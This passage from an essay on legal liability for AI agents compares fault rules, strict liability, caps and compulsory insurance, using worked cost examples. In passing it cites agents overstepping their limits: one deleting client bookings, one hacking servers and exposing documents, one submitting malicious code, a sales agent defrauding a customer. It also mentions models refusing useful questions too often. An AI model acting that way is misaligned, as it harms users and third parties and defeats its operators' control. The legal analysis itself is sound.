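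German courts also expect less of a small business, as they did of the butcher, but more where the danger is greater. A small firm that holds data for hundreds of clients therefore can't use a lack of money as an excuse when an agent deletes it. If the firm can't afford to supervise deletions, it can take away the agent's permission to delete. The agent would mark the bookings it considers duplicates, and an employee would ask the client before removing them.

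## Who bears the loss when supervision was careful

If a court accepts the booking firm's file, client 212 gets nothing for the 11 customers it turned away. The client did not choose the agent and could not have stopped the deletion, while the firm keeps whatever it earns from using agents. The firm can reply that it did everything a careful firm would do. IMDA's working group faced the same problem in the case of Alice's agent, where the hack could still have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. The group left open who should pay in that situation.

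A legislature can give a successful proof of supervision more effect or less:

| Rule | Effect of a successful proof | Who bears the loss if everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|
| **Full release** | The deployer pays nothing | The victim |
| **Release for low-risk uses only** | The deployer pays nothing, unless the use was high-risk | The victim of a low-risk use; the deployer of a high-risk one |
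| **Strict liability with recourse** | The deployer pays the victim, but can reclaim money from others who were at fault | The deployer |
| **Capped strict liability** | The same, but the deployer pays only up to a limit | The deployer up to the limit, the victim above it |
| **Strict liability with compulsory insurance** | The insurer pays the victim; the proof may lower the premium | All insured deployers, through their premiums |

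§ 831 gives a full release. The European Parliament's 2020 draft would have given one only for systems that were not high-risk. Haykel discusses immunity for audited firms, which is also a release, but a firm would earn it before any harm occurred.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

Most of the harm that remains after good supervision is foreseeable, so the objection that it seems unfair to make a firm pay for something nobody could have foreseen doesn't apply to most of it. By the booking firm's own figures, about 78 wrong deletions a year get past its reviewers. The firm knows that some bookings will disappear, even though it can't say whose.

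The IMDA group explained that negligence in common law requires a defendant to have been able to foresee the type of harm, but not the way it came about. For example, a company might not foresee that its trading agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it could foresee that the agent might lose people money. The group conceded that the type of harm can be hard to separate from the way it came about. It also expected that general-purpose agents might one day cause types of harm that nobody had foreseen, and that nobody might be liable for them.

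Some members replied that everyone knows agents act unexpectedly, so a company that deploys one has accepted that risk. They added that the company, or its supplier, chose how much autonomy to give the agent. This is a persuasive reason to make the company pay, but it doesn't work well as a test of foreseeability. If a company only has to foresee that something unforeseen will happen, the test no longer rules out any harm.

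Abungu (2026) would have courts apply broad, claimant-friendly rules to whether a defendant owed a duty of care, and examine the facts closely to decide whether it breached that duty and whether the harm was too remote. A deployer could then not end the case early by arguing that its agent's behaviour was unexpected. It could still win by proving that it supervised the agent carefully, and the victim would then bear the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

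Even before AI agents, legal systems disagreed about who should bear this loss. If a careful employer's driver carelessly runs somebody over, French and English law make the employer pay, while § 831 does not. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses the term "technological exceptionalism" for the common assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive and makes existing liability rules inadequate, and points out that human decisions are imperfect too.

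### A task worth 2 that causes harm of 3

The economist Steven Shavell argues that a fault rule makes people careful in what they do but doesn't make them do less of it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra distance increases the risk to pedestrians, yet hardly any court would call the choice careless. If drivers had to pay for every accident they caused, this driver would take the long route only if the view was worth more than the added risk.

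The liability rule can change whether a firm gives a task to an AI agent. Suppose using the agent is worth 2 to the firm after it pays for careful supervision, but still causes others an expected harm of 3. Under a fault rule, the firm can prove its care and pay nothing, so it uses the agent and gains 2 while others lose an expected 3. Under strict liability, the firm would expect to pay 3 to earn 2, so it gives the task to a person or drops it.

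The result depends on how much the task is worth, and to whom:

| Value to the firm | Expected harm to others | Unpaid benefit to others | Result under a fault rule | Result under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Firm runs it; total −1 | Firm doesn't run it; total 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | Firm runs it; total +2 | Firm runs it and pays the victims; total +2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Firm runs it; total +3 | Firm doesn't run it; total 0 |

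The choice of rule affects only who bears the loss when the task is worth 5, but if the task is worth 2, a court could correct the fault rule by holding that it was careless to run the task at all. Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law can do this for advanced AI, because courts look for a precaution that the defendant should have taken, and there may not be one. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing Lord Reid's 1951 statement in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. A German court could similarly hold under § 831 that the agent was unsuitable for the task.

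Ramakrishnan's answer works for a single large decision, such as whether to release a dangerous model, but less well for the many small tasks that a deployer hands to its agents. A court would have to know that this task earns the firm 2 and not 4. The firm has a much better idea of its own profit, and strict liability gives it a reason to compare that profit with the harm.

### Benefits nobody pays the firm for

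Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, illustrated in the last row of the table, is that it makes a company pay for all the harm it does even though the company isn't paid for all the good. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse too often, and many people will lose useful advice.

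Shavell would keep strict liability and have the state subsidise activities that benefit others. But a developer with a general subsidy would still save money by having its model refuse every risky question. Only a subsidy for particular answers or abilities would change that, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create one or that officials could run it well.

This objection is stronger for developers of general-purpose models than for most deployers. The booking firm's clients pay for its service, so the firm receives much of the benefit its agents create. A hospital that uses an agent to trace infections may be different, because it protects many people who never pay it.

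### Whether strict liability treats careful and careless firms alike

The IMDA group was divided over strict liability. Supporters argued that victims would no longer have to trace a fault through an agent's training, design and deployment, and that companies would have more reason to limit what their products do and improve safeguards. Opponents feared open-ended claims, because the harm an agent does can spread widely and unpredictably. They expected some companies to stay out of the market and users to take less care if somebody else always paid.

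Another objection was that strict liability treats companies that invested in testing and safeguards the same as those that did not. Some members answered that careful companies also knew agents are unpredictable, and that their care shouldn't excuse them.

The objection is correct about a single accident, because the careful firm and the careless one both pay, but over a year the careful firm pays far less. Suppose each harmful deletion costs a client €500. The booking firm then pays €39,000 a year for the 78 that get past its reviewers, plus about €52,000 for 25 hours of review a week at €40 an hour. A careless competitor without reviewers lets all 780 harmful deletions through and pays €390,000, more than four times the booking firm's total of about €91,000.

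The careful firm would do even better under a fault rule, because it would pay only for the reviewers. But a fault rule gives it little reason to do more than a court would demand. Suppose that sending every client a list of the day's deletions each evening would cost €5,000 a year and halve the remaining losses. The lists would save the firm €19,500 under strict liability, but nothing under a fault rule unless the firm expected a court to require them.

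Insurance could still make the objection true. If an insurer covers equal numbers of careful and careless firms and can't tell them apart, it has to charge each about €214,500 a year just to cover claims. The careful firm then helps pay for its competitor's deletions, and the competitor has little reason to hire reviewers.

If Company Y had to compensate everyone whom Alice's agent harmed, Alice would have less reason to tell the agent to ask before acting. The law could preserve some of that incentive by letting Company Y recover part of the money from careless users. This would do little if the damage far exceeded what a private user could pay.

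### Companies that cannot pay

Strict liability assumes that the company can afford the damages. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer can't lose more than it owns, so from its own point of view the catastrophe costs only $5 billion. It has three sets of safety measures to choose from. On a simple calculation, they would cost it the following under strict liability:

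| Safety measures | Price | Chance of a catastrophe | Expected damages the developer pays | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The basic measures cost the developer the least, although the comprehensive ones would reduce the expected damage to everyone from $2 billion to $200 million.

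Ramakrishnan argues that a fault rule works better here because a developer can escape liability by taking more care. That is true if courts regard the advanced measures as sufficient. The developer then pays $50 million for them and owes nothing more, whereas the basic measures would cost it $60 million. But if courts demanded the comprehensive measures, the developer would still save money by buying the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. A fault rule therefore solves only part of the problem. Ramakrishnan accepts that liability alone is inadequate and wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' precautions beforehand.

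Small deployers have the same problem. A company with two employees that holds data for hundreds of clients could go bankrupt after one bad deletion, whichever rule applies.

### Compulsory insurance and caps

Compulsory insurance protects victims when a deployer can't pay. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered it more suitable where harm is more frequent or severe and the operator is less likely to be able to pay for it. Compulsory insurance has worked well for motor vehicles. But insurers may refuse to cover a new risk they have no experience pricing, and a duty to insure would then prevent deployers from using the technology. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas describes insurers as entering uncharted territory, because AI's unpredictability makes it harder to judge whether harm was foreseeable and what caused it.

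The expert group suggested that capping liability could make such risks easier to insure. The IMDA group considered capping the amount and also limiting liability by how far the harm had spread, which it called a "one-hop" or "two-hop" limit. Under a one-hop limit, Company Y might owe damages to the cloud company whose servers the agent hacked, but not to the people whose documents became public.

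A cap partly recreates the problem with a fault rule. If it reduces the firm's expected payment from 3 to 1.5, the firm will again run the task worth 2, which makes society worse off by 1. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) note in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that sharing the remaining risk between the injurer and the victim can't produce an optimal result either. A cap may still be worth having if no insurer would otherwise offer cover, but a legislature should adopt it for that reason and set it as high as insurers will accept.

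Even when insurance is compulsory, some victims have no insurer to claim from. The expert group would add a compensation fund for damage by uninsured or unidentified technology. Because victims of cybercrime often can't find out who attacked them, it also suggested that the state might compensate those who are seriously injured, as it does victims of violent crime.

### Who should be strictly liable

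The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would reserve strict liability for technology that can typically cause significant harm, for example because it operates in public spaces. Its examples include vehicles, drones and delivery robots above a certain weight and speed. If a transport robot malfunctions, leaves its factory and hits someone in the street, the group thinks the victim should not have to prove that anyone was careless. It would generally leave household appliances and stationary surgical robots under the existing rules.

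The booking firm would not be strictly liable under this proposal, especially since strict liability typically covers physical harm to people or property, not purely financial loss. But weight and speed are poor guides to the danger of software. If the maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's malicious code, the code could have reached many strangers' computers. The experts' more general test, which combines the potential frequency and severity of harm, suits such agents better.

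If several companies operate a system, the experts would place strict liability on the one with more control over the risk. They distinguish a *frontend operator*, which decides when and for what purpose to use the technology, from a *backend operator*, which continuously determines its features. The booking firm is the frontend operator of its agents, and a provider that keeps updating them would be the backend operator. The firm probably has more control over deletions if it sets the agents' permissions, but the provider may have more if the firm can't change those permissions.

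Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, would make deployers liable for wrongful harm that a machine causes in the course of its work, even if the deployer was careful. The machine would legally count as acting for the deployer, without becoming a legal person. Huberman argues that otherwise the law would treat the harm much like a natural disaster and leave the loss with a victim who did nothing wrong. The argument doesn't depend on the machines being dangerous, because an autonomous machine may well be safer than the person it replaces.

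A court would still have to decide whether the machine's conduct was wrongful. Ramakrishnan points out that this judgment could become circular. If nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, its error rate is also the profession's error rate, so comparing the model with the profession will never show that the model was careless. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model relies on a faulty database supplied by its developer and identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible for a user. The developer may have been careless in supplying the database even if the model's conduct was reasonable given the information it had.

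These are good reasons not to replace negligence with vicarious liability, but weaker reasons against having both, at least for deployers. Many of Ramakrishnan's objections concern developers, whose models often leave their control, while a deployer's agent is still working for the deployer when it causes the damage.

Ramakrishnan would instead develop the law of negligence for model developers. Their duty of care would extend to financial and emotional harm when a model acts much like a serious human wrongdoer, for example when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer. If a model had clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer itself would have to prove that it had taken care, which would bring American law close to § 831.

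For deployers, the best of these rules is probably a release for low-risk uses, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for the rest. A client of the booking firm can compare suppliers and negotiate over who bears the risk of a lost booking, although a small client may have little bargaining power. A pedestrian can't negotiate with the owner of a delivery robot, and the pedestrian's injuries may be far worse than a day's lost rentals.

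### What proof of supervision is worth under strict liability

Under strict liability, careful supervision no longer defeats the victim's claim, but it can help the deployer recover the money from another party. Suppose the provider changed the agent's model without notice, and the new model misread the notes on client 212's bookings. The deploying firm compensates the client and then claims against the provider. If both were at fault, they share the loss, and good evidence of supervision reduces the firm's share.

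Yao rejects a simple choice between blaming the user and blaming the company that built the system, because tort law has long been able to divide liability among several parties. Under the expert group's proposal, a company that had paid the victim could normally recover from each of the other liable companies only that company's own share. But if several companies together supplied parts of one system, such as its hardware, software and cloud services, the company that paid could recover their combined share from any of them. Otherwise it would have to work out how much each had contributed to a failure inside a system it can't see into.

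The IMDA group warned that the technical evidence could make such disputes slow, and suggested that the law might name one company to pay the victim first. A provider with more bargaining power may also have used its contract to bar the deployer's claim. If nobody was at fault, the deployer has no one to claim against and bears the loss.

The proof may be most valuable for getting cheaper insurance. In the earlier example, an insurer that could not identify careful firms had to charge each firm €214,500, although the booking firm's clients lose only €39,000 a year. Convincing the insurer that it is careful could therefore save the booking firm up to €175,500 a year, more than three times the cost of its reviewers.

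Supervision also matters when the law punishes a firm. A regulator can fine a firm for poor controls whether or not a victim sues, as the SEC did with Knight Capital. American courts can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a defendant that was recklessly indifferent to others. Ramakrishnan expects evidence of serious carelessness to increase what a company pays even under strict liability, through punitive damages and larger jury awards for pain and suffering. A dated note explaining why the firm accepted a known weakness could help it, but an ignored warning would count against it.

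But strict liability also gives a deployer a reason to keep fewer records, because the victim still has to prove that the agent caused the harm, and a log may be the only evidence of that. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about developers, which can log how people use a model on their own servers but not one that anybody can download. Under a fault rule like § 831, a deployer that keeps no log loses its best defence. Strict liability removes that defence and with it this reason to keep a log, so the expert group's presumption against a defendant whose log is missing would be needed more.
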